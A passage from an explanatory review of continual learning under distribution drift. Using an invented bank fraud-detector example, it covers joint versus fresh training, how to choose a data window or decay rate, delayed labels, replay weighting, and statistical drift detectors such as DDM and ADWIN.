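Part of the joint network's advantage on CLEAR may come from longer training rather than from old data. By the tenth year, it had trained for ten times as many steps as the fresh network, which had just started over. A network that kept its weights but trained only on current photographs might have gained much of the same benefit. The experiments didn't include such a network, so they can't separate the effect of the old photographs from that of the old weights.

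On the five unrelated datasets, joint training lost by four percentage points. Learning to recognize cars is of limited use for recognizing desserts. The test also made sharing harder than necessary because all five datasets used the same 30 outputs, so an output that stood for a kind of car in one task stood for a kind of aircraft in the next. The estimated instability was 0.017, or 1.7 points, which is less than half of the gap. If that estimate is right, the joint learner also learned more slowly, as expected if old data diluted the new.

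None of these sequences crossed from positive to negative over the lengths tested. CLEAR stayed positive, while the unrelated datasets and the robot tasks were already negative at the shortest length. The direct evidence for the break-even formula comes from simulations of simple linear learners, where the predicted length was typically within a factor of 1.2 of the simulated length.

### Scrambled pixels and wrong labels

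The researchers made tasks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, so they could control how much the tasks differed. In one version, they scrambled the pixels in a square at the centre of every picture, differently for each task, and left the labels unchanged. In the other, they gave some of the training pictures in each task wrong labels.

Larger changes lowered transfer efficiency by about the same amount at every task length, as expected if the instability is constant. The joint learner's transient error was several orders of magnitude smaller than the fresh learner's, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the instability and the cold-start penalty.

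Instability was estimated in two ways. The first was to train both learners until they converged and compare their errors. The second, which required less computation, was to train a separate network on each task and measure how badly it did on the others.

| Change between tasks | Joint error minus fresh error, after convergence | Error of networks tested on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled 16 × 16 patch | −0.021 | 0.03 |
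| Scrambled whole picture (32 × 32) | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 10% wrong labels | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 30% wrong labels | 0.047 | 0.008 |
| 50% wrong labels | 0.137 | 0.008 |

The two estimates rank these tasks differently, though the paper treats them as agreeing on the order of the benchmarks. Scrambling the whole picture looks by far the worst by the quick estimate and nearly harmless by the direct one. A network trained on one scramble is useless on another, but a single network can apparently learn several scrambles with almost no lasting harm. The quick estimate is also barely affected by wrong labels, which did the most lasting harm. So if last month's detector does badly on this month's fraud, the bank can't conclude that training on both months would hurt.

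The wrong labels are closer to bad record-keeping than to a contradicted task, one whose learned answers are no longer correct. The test pictures had the correct labels throughout, so the right answers never changed. A real change of rule, such as the one that made machine-speed checkout legitimate, could produce a different instability.

### Results on robot tasks

The ten robot tasks come from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pushing an object. Both learners used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains an actor network to choose the arm's movements and a critic network to estimate how much reward they will lead to. The tasks came in order from easy to hard. The joint learner received a label for the current task and kept practising all the earlier ones.

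Fresh training succeeded in 51.4% of attempts on average and joint training in 27.4%. Results varied widely around these averages, by ±0.318 for fresh training and ±0.353 for joint training, though the reported uncertainty of the difference is only ±0.03. Much of the variation probably comes from the tasks themselves. The fresh learners easily learned to close a drawer, but did not learn to insert a peg or to pick up and place an object within the time allowed. A few tasks with high instability accounted for most of the joint learner's disadvantage.

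Nearly all of the loss was lasting. The estimated instability was 0.252, so the joint learner's head start made up for only about 0.012. But some of the fresh learners had clearly not mastered their tasks by the end, so it is not quite accurate to call this comparison "converged".

The joint learner also spent less and less of its training on the task that determined its score. Both learners made 500 updates per round, but by the tenth task, only about a tenth of the joint learner's new experience came from the current task. It collected five times as much experience in total as the fresh learner, but from the sixth task onward, it collected less on the current task. This drawback of keeping everything is unavoidable on a fixed budget. A bank with spare computing power could reduce it by training the joint learner for longer.

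A wider critic might have changed the result. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained single learners on the same ten tasks simultaneously. Starting from layers 1,024 units wide, they could shrink the actor with little loss, but performance fell substantially when they cut the critic to 400 or 200 units. The −0.240 came from networks with critics 400 units wide. The joint critic had to estimate rewards for up to ten tasks, while each fresh critic of the same size handled only one.

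In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result on other control tasks. Ordinary soft actor-critic got worse when they scaled it up to many tasks, but joint training beat even well-tuned single-task learners after they switched to a much larger, regularized critic with a different error function and gave the network a learned description of each task. They estimate that the larger critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement. In one design, with a separate output for each of nine humanoid tasks, joint training overtook single-task training only once the network was large enough. Gradients from different tasks also conflicted less often in larger networks.

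Both studies ran the tasks at the same time, so neither repeats the experiment in which tasks arrived one after another. But they make it unlikely that −0.240 is a fixed property of the ten robot tasks. If a bank finds that old data hurt its detector, it should try a larger model before deleting the data.

### Why learning rate and parametrization change the answer

The learning rate can decide the matter even if the data and the network stay the same. Take the learner with one weight again, and let the best value for that weight take a random step, with variance σ², from each task to the next. After k tasks, with k large, the fresh learner starts at an expected squared distance of about kσ² from the current best value. With learning rate η, its extra error over the whole task adds up to about

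Δ_fresh ≈ kσ² / 4η

The joint learner settles on the average of all past best values. Its expected squared distance from the current one is about kσ²/3, so its instability is about half of that, or kσ²/6. If we ignore its small transient error and its noise, the break-even length is

N* ≈ (kσ² / 4η) / (kσ² / 6) = 1.5 / η

The break-even point depends on the learning rate but not on the size of the steps, because larger steps make the cold start and the compromise worse in the same proportion. Break-even comes after about 15 steps with η = 0.1 and about 150 with η = 0.01, because a slower learner loses more from a cold start. If each task lasts 50 steps, a learner with the higher rate should start afresh and a learner with the lower rate should keep everything, even though both face the same tasks.

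A similar thing happens with parametrization, which is how a network scales its outputs and weight updates as its layers get wider. According to *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024), there is only one such choice to make if a wide network is to train well, and it controls how "rich" the training is. At the lazy end, the features inside the network hardly change and it learns by recombining the ones it started with, while at the rich end it learns new features.

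Lanzillotta and colleagues compared the two ends in simulated three-layer linear networks, which could represent the same functions under either parametrization. Instability was several orders of magnitude higher in the lazy networks, so joint training did much worse in them. They tried 15 learning rates for each learner and used the best, so a poor choice of rate probably doesn't explain the difference.

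Lazy training can help other kinds of learners by reducing forgetting. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) found that wider networks forget less in continual learning only if the extra width makes training lazier. If the features hardly move, new training has less chance to overwrite old answers. This doesn't conflict with the result on joint training, which concerns how well a network fits a new task while it trains on old ones. A network that forgets little may still be poorly suited to joint training.

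The break-even length therefore depends on the learner as well as the data stream. If the bank changes its model, learning rate or training schedule, it has to measure it again.

### Limits of the comparison

The theory assumes learners are told when each task begins, but a bank would have to detect this itself. In the invented example, a fraud detector that reset after wrongly detecting a new task would make about 300 extra mistakes with no benefit. If it missed a real change, it would keep treating the old and new kinds of fraud as a single task.

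The bank would also need to know how long the new task will last, since the right choice at 3,000 steps is the wrong one at 24,000. It can avoid this forecast if it has enough computation to train two detectors. It can use the joint detector at first, train a fresh one in the background, and switch once the fresh one makes fewer mistakes on recent payments. The switch comes well before the break-even length, because at break-even the fresh detector has already made up for all its early mistakes. But training two detectors takes twice the computation, and the theory compares learners that use the same amount.

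The analysis also makes the strong assumption that both learners converge. In many real streams, the data will change again before either learner has levelled off. The decomposition and the existence of a break-even length hold for any learners that converge, but the formulas for instability and for the effect of the learning rate also rely on quadratic errors and small learning rates. Experiments support the same pattern in deep networks but do not prove it.

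Transfer efficiency also counts only errors on the current task. By the end of the five image datasets, the fresh network had trained only on pets since its last reset, so a test on all five would almost certainly have favoured the joint network. No sequence in the experiments returned to an earlier task either, so they measured whether old knowledge helps with a new task, but not whether it helps when an old task returns. That benefit would matter most for tasks like detecting the scam that returns with every sales season.

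Finally, the comparison gives the whole past a single value. A history that is half useful and half harmful could have a transfer efficiency near zero, so the bank might conclude that its old data hardly matter, when it should keep what it knows about fake shops and drop its old rule about fast checkouts. The same paper partly avoids this all-or-nothing choice with a learner that trains only on a window of recent tasks.

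## Choosing how much of the past to train on

The simplest way to forget is by age. The learner drops everything older than some cutoff, or gives each example less weight as it gets older. A bank can apply either rule to its fraud detector without knowing which kinds of fraud its old payments involved. It only has to choose the cutoff or how quickly the weights shrink.

### Too little data or too much old data

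Suppose that the fraud detector trains only on the r most recent payments, which make up its window. If the window is short, chance patterns in a small sample mislead the training, which causes statistical error. If the window is long, some of the payments come from a time when fraud looked different, which causes drift error. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the standard upper limits for both. Leaving out constants, they add up to

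E(r) = √(v/r) + rD

Here v is the complexity of the model, or more exactly its VC dimension, the largest number of examples to which models of this kind can fit every possible set of yes-or-no labels. D is the most that any such model's error rate can change from one payment to the next. A longer window reduces the statistical error but increases the drift error. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

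r* = (v / 4D²)^(1/3)

With v = 10 and D = 0.001, the best window is about 136 payments. If drift is ten times slower, the best window is about 630 payments.

| Window | Statistical error | Total if D = 0.001 | Total if D = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.577 | 0.607 | 0.580 |
| 136 | 0.271 | 0.407 | 0.285 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.756 | 0.189 |
| 2,500 | 0.063 | 2.563 | 0.313 |

These totals are useful for comparing windows, but they don't predict error rates, and one of them is greater than 1. A wrong guess about drift raises the total by 86% if the bank uses a window of 630 where 136 is best, and by 51% if it uses 136 where 630 is best. If the bank is unsure, erring on the short side is safer.

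More complex models need longer windows. If v is eight times as large, the best window doubles, and so does the total error at that window. A simple model may therefore be more accurate when the world changes quickly, even if a complex one would be more accurate in a stable world.

*On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* (Zaidi, Webb and colleagues, 2018) tests this on artificial streams of 5,000 examples, using three Bayesian classifiers with windows of 20, 50 and 500 examples. The table gives each classifier's error rate with its best window.

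| Drift | Simple classifier | Intermediate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25.3% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Slow | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Faster drift favoured simpler classifiers, as expected, and usually shorter windows, but the two more complex classifiers did better with longer windows when drift was fast. Zaidi and colleagues explain that no window was right for the parts of the data that kept changing, because a short one held too few examples and a long one held too many outdated ones. A long window at least helped with the few parts that never changed, but any single window has to apply the same cutoff to stable and changing knowledge.

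### Finding the window without knowing the drift

The formula for r* requires D, which a bank doesn't know. Unlike earlier methods, Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need an upper limit on the drift in advance.

The algorithm starts with a window containing only the most recent example. At each stage, it compares the last r examples with the last 2r by finding the largest difference between the average errors of any model in the family on the two windows. If that difference is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is a limit on the statistical error that shrinks roughly as 1/√r, the algorithm doubles the window and repeats the test. Otherwise it stops and trains on the last r examples.

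The algorithm doesn't need to estimate the drift. It only needs to test whether doubling the window from r to 2r examples would help. Doubling reduces the statistical error by a known amount, and the drift error it adds can't exceed the true difference between the two windows. If the measured difference is small enough to be noise, doubling can't raise the limit on the overall error. If it is larger, the distribution was noticeably different from today's at some point in the last 2r examples, and every longer window would include that point.

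With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error is at most a constant times

min over r of [ √(v/r) + Δ_r + √(log(log(r+1)/δ) / r) ]

where Δ_r is the largest difference between today's distribution and any other in the window. The last term is the small price of testing several windows. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do substantially better.

The adaptive algorithm's guarantee depends on how far the distribution has moved, which can be much less than the sum of the individual changes. Suppose the distribution changes by 0.001 with every payment but moves back and forth, so it was never more than 0.001 from where it is today. A method given only the size of each change would use around 100 examples and could guarantee an error of around 0.1. The adaptive algorithm can use the whole history, and the drift adds only about 0.001 to its error bound.

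In practice, the algorithm's constants can make it choose too long a window. The disagreement can never exceed 0.5, since the shorter window is half of the longer one. But with v = 10 and S(r) = √(v/r), the threshold 4S(r) stays above 0.5 until r passes 640. The algorithm therefore couldn't stop before 1,024 examples, even where the best window is 136. A bank would probably have to lower the threshold and give up the formal guarantee.

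If the family includes the exact opposite of each of its models, the bank can compute the disagreement without trying every model. It takes the last 2r payments, reverses the labels of the newer half, and trains a model on the result. If the model can fit both the older labels and the reversed newer ones, the right answers have changed. If it can do no better than chance, the two halves agree. With a million past payments, the algorithm makes at most 19 of these tests, and their training sets add up to just over a million payments, so the tests take about as much computation as training once on the whole history.

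Each test needs the model with the lowest possible error, and for many families of models no efficient method can find it. Mazzetto and Upfal show that an approximation is enough. If the bank can compute the disagreement only to within a factor α, the guarantee gets worse by a factor of at most about α².

The bank also has to know v in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes this requirement for the simpler problem of estimating how often each possible value occurs, such as each shop's share of payments. The older algorithm needs the number of possible shops, which changes as shops open and close. The newer one estimates the complexity from the data. If a few shops receive most of the payments, the statistical error is smaller than a bound based on the number of shops, so a shorter window is enough.

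Financial forecasters now use similar methods. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) looks for the longest recent window in which the shift is negligible. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) estimates the error from noise and the error from stale data for each window, then picks the window with the lowest total. It estimates the error from stale data as the window's largest disagreement with any shorter window, minus what noise could explain.

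### When recent labels are incomplete

All of these methods can fail if the most recent labels are provisional. A customer may take weeks to notice and report a fraudulent payment, and until then the bank's records show it as legitimate. Suppose the bank processes 10,000 payments a week and the true fraud rate is always 1%.

| Week | Frauds reported so far | Share of that week's fraud |
|---|---|---|
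| Latest | 20 | 20% |
| One week earlier | 60 | 60% |
| Two weeks earlier | 90 | 90% |
| Three weeks earlier | 100 | 100% |

The latest week seems to have a fraud rate of 0.2%. An adaptive window would treat the difference between weeks as drift and discard the older weeks, which have the most complete labels. The bank would underestimate fraud by 80%. Using all four weeks would give 0.675%, which is too low but much closer to the true rate.

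Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) prove in *Drift or Immaturity?* that several common adaptive rules get worse in this situation as the data grows. A larger sample makes it more certain that the weeks differ, so the rule ends up keeping only the newest week, even though every other window would give a smaller error.

They correct for incomplete reports by dividing the number of reported frauds by the number of payments, counting each week's payments only in proportion to how complete that week's reports should be. In this example, the rate is 270 / (10,000 × 2.7) = 1%. After this correction, an adaptive rule can again weigh noise against real drift. Correcting the labels reduced the error in classifiers' predicted rates by 73% in tests on small-business loans and by 91% in tests on federal civil cases.

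The correction depends on knowing how quickly reports arrive, which the bank would have to learn from older weeks. If a new app alert makes customers report fraud sooner, the bank will mistake early reports for extra fraud. In an example from Yin and colleagues, outcomes that arrive 30% faster than expected inflate the estimated rate by 19%.

### Three kinds of drift

The best window also depends on whether the tasks keep changing in one direction. Lanzillota and colleagues studied this with a learner that trains on the last W tasks and carries its weights over from each task to the next. With W = 1, it trains only on the current task, and as W grows, it approaches joint training.

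They describe the drift by m(W), the expected squared distance between the best weights for two tasks that are W tasks apart. If each task lasts N steps, the part of the learner's error that depends on the window is roughly proportional to

a m(W) + b m(W) / (N W²)

where a and b are constants. The term with a is the cost of compromise, or instability, within the window. The term with b is the cost of catching up when a new task enters the window and the oldest one leaves. This moves the window's average by 1/W of the distance between those two tasks, so longer windows give the learner a steadier target.

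| How the best weights move | m(W) | Best window |
|---|---|---|
| Within fixed limits | Constant | All past tasks |
| Steadily in one direction | Proportional to W² | The current task |
| In a random walk | Proportional to W | Some finite number of tasks |

In a bounded world, very old tasks are no further from the present than fairly recent ones. For instance, the mix of groceries, travel and gifts that customers buy may vary within the same range year after year. Adding older tasks to an already long window then doesn't increase the mismatch with the present, and it makes the training target more stable. This applies to windows that are already long, so there is still a break-even length.

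With steady drift, as when customers move a little more of their shopping online every month, each extra past task pulls the average further behind without reducing how much catching up the learner has to do. When the change is a random walk, as when the typical fraud amount wanders up and down, old tasks lose relevance more slowly, so a moderate window gives a steadier target with tolerable lag.

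For a random walk, the theory also gives the best length. For a learner with a single weight and a learning rate of η, it is approximately

W* = √(3(1 − ρ²) / (2ηN)) / (1 − ρ), with ρ = (1 − η)^N

where ρ is the fraction of an initial gap that remains after training on one task. With η = 0.01, this reproduces the optimal windows that Lanzillota and colleagues report for their simulations, if we round to whole tasks and use at least one.

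| Steps per task | Best window in tasks | Best window in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | 173 |
| 10 | 17 | 170 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

For tasks of up to 100 steps, the best window covers roughly 170 to 200 steps, however many tasks that includes. Over most of this range, the number of tasks in the window falls about as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of steps per task, although the paper describes it as falling in proportion to 1/√N. A learner with only a few steps per task never fully catches up before the target moves, so it benefits more from a steady target.

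Like the break-even length, the best window doesn't depend on the size of the random steps. This learner can draw unlimited fresh examples from every task in its window, so a longer window doesn't reduce statistical error. The earlier trade-off, in which faster drift calls for a shorter window, therefore doesn't apply. A bank with only a few hundred confirmed cases of a new scam has to consider both drift and statistical error.

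In the simulations, the learner with the optimal window did at least as well as joint and fresh training at every task length. But the simulations all used simple quadratic errors, and Lanzillota and colleagues note that any fixed window becomes wrong if the kind of drift changes.

A learner can hedge by using windows of several sizes at once. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) found that after a shift, a model with a window of 2,000 examples adapted more slowly than one with a window of 100 but eventually performed better. Its proposed system therefore combines models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 examples.

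### Hard windows and gradual decay

A hard window gives every example full weight until it drops out. Exponential decay reduces the weight a little at each step, so an example that is n steps old has weight (1 − μ)^n, where μ is the forgetting factor. *Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning* (Zhao and Zhou, 2017) compares 1/μ to the size of a window, since an example 1/μ steps old has about 37% of the weight of a new one. A window of 2/μ is the closest match in noise and average age. For example, under either decay with μ = 0.002 or a window of 1,000, the training data are about 500 steps old on average, and the estimates are about equally noisy.

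The two rules behave differently after a sudden change. Suppose the right answers change after 10,000 payments. The table shows how much of the training weight still comes from payments before the change.

| Payments since the change | Keep everything | Window of 1,000 | Decay with μ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 500 | 95% | 50% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 67% | 0% | Less than 0.01% |

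Decay removes outdated answers faster at first, but the window removes them all after 1,000 payments. Keeping everything is much slower than either, because the share of old data eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t after t steps, as *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) also finds.

Decay can also save memory. A learner usually has to store the examples in a window so that it can remove them later. Zhao and Zhou's linear learner instead uses each example once and then discards it. For d inputs, it keeps a d × d table of running totals, so 100 inputs take 10,000 numbers however long the stream is. It was significantly more accurate than the same learner without forgetting on 19 of 20 datasets and about equal on the other. But when it forgot too fast, with μ = 0.5, it did worse than without forgetting.

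It is less clear whether decay is more accurate than a window. Zhao and Zhou's method beat sliding windows on most datasets, but the windowed methods used different kinds of model. Zaidi and colleagues tried both rules with the same classifiers. Under fast drift, the simple classifier's error was 18.6% with decay and 25.3% with a window, but under medium drift the window was slightly better, at 5.3% compared with 6.0%. Their fastest decay corresponds to a window of about 13 examples, but their shortest window was 20, so part of decay's advantage under fast drift may come from forgetting faster rather than from forgetting gradually.

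A network that keeps training already forgets by a kind of decay. If a learner has one weight and moves it a fraction η of the way towards each new target, the influence of every earlier example is multiplied by 1 − η at each step. In a large network this happens unevenly, because new data may hardly affect some of the old knowledge. Setting a window or decay rate for the data gives the bank more control over what the network forgets.

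### Choosing old data for their usefulness

A replay buffer doesn't have to favour recent data. The learner can give each past example i any weight w_i, as long as the weights add up to 1. The trade-off then becomes

√(v Σ w_i²) + Σ w_i d_i

where d_i is the difference between today's distribution and the one that example i came from. A window is the special case in which the last r examples each have weight 1/r and all others have none. With free choice of weights, the learner can skip a bad month and use a good one before it. Mazzetto and Upfal describe earlier methods that estimate these differences and choose the weights accordingly. Such methods need several examples from each distribution, which a bank with thousands of payments a day could collect as long as fraud doesn't change by the minute.

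Smith, Valkov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning*, choose replay data in a different way. They argue that storage is cheap and computation is expensive, so their learner keeps all past data but replays only a little at a time. At each training step, it tests a few examples from every old task and keeps a running average f_i of how much worse it has become at task i. It then draws replay examples from that task with probability

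p_i = exp(f_i / t) / Σ exp(f_j / t)

where a smaller t concentrates replay on the most forgotten tasks. The learner leaves out one new example for every old one it replays, so it doesn't train on more data overall. This reduced forgetting by up to 10% at no extra training cost.

The method suits a learner whose old tasks all still matter, but it would be a poor choice for the fraud detector. Suppose f is 0.9 for machine-speed checkout, where the right answers have reversed, and 0.1 for both fake shops and cloned stripes. With t = 0.5, about 71% of the replayed payments would come from the checkout task and 14% from each of the other two tasks, even though only one of them will return. As the detector got better at the new rule, it would replay more of the old, wrong answers.

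To favour useful data, the score must measure whether training on a task's old examples lowers the error on current ones. One candidate is the product of the old and new gradients, which is positive when the two agree, but it is only a local estimate and can change from step to step. Lanzillota and colleagues suggest replacing their window with a learned, selective replay rule, but leave this to future work.

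### Why age fails for a scam that comes in waves

Age is a reasonable guide to relevance when the world changes gradually and never returns to an earlier state. The fake-shop scam doesn't follow that pattern. Suppose it appears for four weeks around the big sales and then disappears for 48. A new wave is just beginning, and the right answers for machine-speed checkout changed eight weeks ago.

An eight-week window contains only correct checkout labels but no examples from last year's wave. A 52-week window contains the whole wave, but 44 weeks of its checkout data, or about 85%, follow the old rule. No single length suits both tasks, and decay has the same problem. If 1/μ is eight weeks, even the last payments of the previous wave have only about 0.25% of the weight of today's, while data from before the checkout change still make up about 37% of the total weight.

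Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm can't solve this either, because it considers only unbroken stretches of recent data. As it searches backward from the new wave, it first reaches months without fake shops. If it detects that these months differ from the present, it stops before reaching last year's wave. Its guarantee still holds, because it compares the chosen window only with other windows that end today.

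Weighting examples by their similarity to current payments can leave out the quiet months between waves of a scam, provided that the bank still has last year's data. During those months, the old scam examples resemble nothing in the stream, so their weight is close to zero. They regain their weight once a new wave begins and current payments resemble them again. If the bank deleted everything with a low weight, it would lose these examples while it had no new ones to replace them, so before deleting them it also needs to estimate whether the scam will return.

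A simpler improvement is to give each kind of fraud its own window. The method in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* keeps the K most recent examples of each state of the system it monitors. If the bank did this with K = 5,000, its fake-shop examples would stay in memory through the year because no newer ones would replace them. The outdated checkout labels would be gone after 5,000 newly labelled checkouts. But the cloned-stripe examples would stay in memory forever, because no new ones would arrive once swipes had stopped.

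## Detecting a shift and setting how much to forget

A fixed window or decay rate makes a learner forget at the same pace whether or not anything has changed. The bank could instead have its fraud detector forget only when the data show a shift. To do this, the bank needs a drift detector, or monitor, which tracks a statistic such as the error rate and raises an alarm when it moves further than chance would explain. The bank also needs a rule for how much the fraud detector should forget after an alarm.

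### Monitoring the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), proposed the drift detection method (DDM), which researchers still use as a standard of comparison. DDM keeps a running count of the model's mistakes. If the error rate over i payments is p, its standard error is

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

While the data stay the same, p should fall as the model learns, and s should shrink as payments accumulate. DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min.

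Suppose the lowest point came after 900 payments, 90 of which the fraud detector got wrong. Then p_min is 10% and s_min is 1 percentage point, so the warning comes when p + s reaches 12% and the alarm when it reaches 13%. The running error rate p therefore only has to reach about 11% for the warning and 12% for the alarm.

If the error rate on new payments jumps to 30%, the warning comes after about 47 payments and the alarm after about 99. DDM then discards the old model and trains a new one on only the roughly 50 payments since the warning.

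DDM gets slower as its history gets longer, because new mistakes have less effect on a long running average. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced a method called ADWIN that largely avoids this. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and compares its older and newer parts at different split points. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

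ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1

Here n_0 and n_1 are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm at each step. Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, state two guarantees. If the true average hasn't changed, the chance that ADWIN shrinks the window at any step is at most δ. If the true averages of the two parts differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN shrinks the window with probability at least 1 − δ. (That paper prints m at twice the value above, but the usual proof of the first guarantee needs the smaller value.)

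The table compares the two methods for a fraud detector that starts with an error rate of 10%. It assumes that δ is 0.05 and that mistakes arrive at exactly their average rate.

| Payments before the change | New error rate | Payments until DDM's alarm | Payments until ADWIN drops the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 30% | 99 | 169 |
| 90,000 | 30% | About 910 | About 200 |
| 900 | 12% | Never | Never |
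| 90,000 | 12% | About 10,200 | About 25,800 |

If machine-speed checkouts make up a tenth of the bank's payments and the error rate on them rises from 10% to 30%, while the rate on other payments stays at 10%, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 12%. With a short history, neither method would react to this change except by chance.

### Monitoring the inputs alone

Some monitors, such as D3, need no labels. D3 trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the inputs have changed. A monitor like this could quickly pick up a rise in shopping abroad, but it can't detect a change in the rule linking inputs to labels if the inputs stay the same. Lamaakal and colleagues proved that no test on unlabelled inputs can detect such a change.

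Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared 14 monitors for detecting shifts in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. They shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing shifts, then introduced one change at a random point, with 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. They ranked the monitors by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes caught.

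ABCD(X), a monitor that uses only the inputs, ranked first on every dataset when the change suddenly rearranged the input columns, but its average rank was 13.1 when the change relabelled one class as another. SEED, which compares short-term and long-term error rates, had an average rank of 2.7 for the rearranged columns and 1.1 for the relabelled class. An input-only monitor is therefore a poor choice for finding contradicted tasks, because their inputs may look exactly as they did before.

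### Missed changes and false alarms

A monitor's performance also depends on the model whose mistakes it tracks. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran DDM on the same artificial stream with different models. False alarms came an average of 238,456 examples apart with naive Bayes, a simple classifier, and 1,408 apart with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. For a bank with 10,000 payments a week, that would mean one false alarm about every 24 weeks with naive Bayes and about seven a week with the tree. But DDM missed 70% of the real changes with naive Bayes, compared with 40% with the tree.

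Iovine and colleagues compared ten monitors on 16 datasets, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the most changes and was among the fastest, but it raised more false alarms. DDM and Page–Hinkley, which adds up how far recent errors exceed their average, raised fewer but were slower.

Page–Hinkley did much worse in Cerqueira and colleagues' comparison, where it was among the weakest monitors in nearly every condition, even after tuning. The two comparisons used different data and models. Cerqueira and colleagues also tuned each monitor on other datasets, while Iovine and colleagues kept the default settings. A bank should therefore test monitors on its own records before relying on either ranking. Both comparisons found gradual changes harder to detect than sudden ones.

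The evidence on DDM's false alarms is also mixed. Gama and colleagues reported no alarms on census data collected at a single point in time. But *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) found that DDM's default settings produced false alarms in 80% of runs on artificial streams that never changed. One likely reason is that DDM repeats its test after every example, so a long stream gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. It also compares the current error rate with the lowest so far, which may have been low by chance.

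### Late and missing labels

Error monitors can't measure errors until labels arrive. A monitor Oda tested detected rule changes after 1,300 examples with no label delay, 2,300 with a delay of 1,000 examples, and 3,300 with a delay of 2,000. If fraud reports take three weeks to become complete and the bank processes 10,000 payments a week, an alarm based on complete reports comes at least 30,000 payments late.

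Provisional labels arrive sooner but can hide a change. If the model misses a fraud that no one has reported yet, the miss counts as a correct answer, so the measured error rate may stay low during the first weeks of a new scam.

Some labels never arrive. If the fraud detector blocks a legitimate machine-speed checkout, the customer may shop elsewhere, and the bank won't learn that its rule is out of date. The bank could get these labels by letting through a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block, though some of these would be fraudulent. Cerqueira and colleagues assumed in their comparison that every label arrives immediately, so their results are probably optimistic for a bank.

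### Forgetting everything after an alarm

Research on monitors is largely about detecting whether a change occurred. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that this work gives little guidance on what to do next, beyond implicitly assuming that an alarm should trigger retraining. DDM is built on the same assumption and discards everything from before the warning.

Restarting the learner after an alarm works well if the old answers have all become wrong. In one artificial stream that Gama and colleagues used, each change reversed the right answer for every input. A neural network without DDM ended with an error rate of 48.9%, while one that restarted after DDM's alarms ended with 1.9%.

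DDM was also tested on Australian electricity prices, where nobody knew when the data had changed. A decision tree trained on all the data got 18.7% of the last day's cases wrong. Training only on the data that DDM kept reduced this to 10.4%. That equalled the error from the best of 134 possible training sets, chosen with hindsight.

A fraud detector's knowledge rarely becomes useless all at once. If the checkout rule changed and DDM raised an alarm, the bank would lose the old rule and everything its detector had learned about fake shops, and it would have only a few dozen payments to retrain from scratch.

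### Weakening old knowledge with a change variable

A gentler response is to keep the old estimates but make them easier to change. *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning* (Li, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) does this with a learner that stores a mean μ and a variance Σ for its weights. These describe the posterior, which is the distribution over the weights given the data so far. The posterior becomes the prior, or starting distribution, for the next batch.

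A change variable c decides whether to use the old posterior as it is. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if something has:

c = 0: prior = Normal(μ, Σ)

c = 1: prior = Normal(μ, Σ/β), with β between 0 and 1

Broadening the posterior in this way is called tempering. It keeps the old mean but multiplies the precision (1 divided by the variance) by β.

For example, a learner might estimate a single quantity with a mean of 0 and a precision of 100. Each new observation has a variance of 1, so its precision is also 1. One observation has a weight of 1/(100 + 1), or about 1%, in the updated mean. If β is 0.1, tempering cuts the old precision to 10, and the observation's weight rises to 1/(10 + 1), or about 9%.

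To decide between the two priors, the learner compares how well each one predicts the new batch x:

P(c = 1 | x) = σ(log [p(x | c = 1) / p(x | c = 0)] + log [p(c = 1) / p(c = 0)])

where σ converts log odds to a probability. Suppose the next batch contains 20 observations with an average of 1. This batch is about 94 times as likely under the broadened prior. If the probability of a change was 5% beforehand, it is now 83%. The estimate moves to 0.67 with tempering, compared with 0.17 without it.

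A single batch may not show whether a shift has occurred, so the learner can track several possible histories of shifts at once and drop the least likely as more data arrive. This lets it correct an earlier decision.

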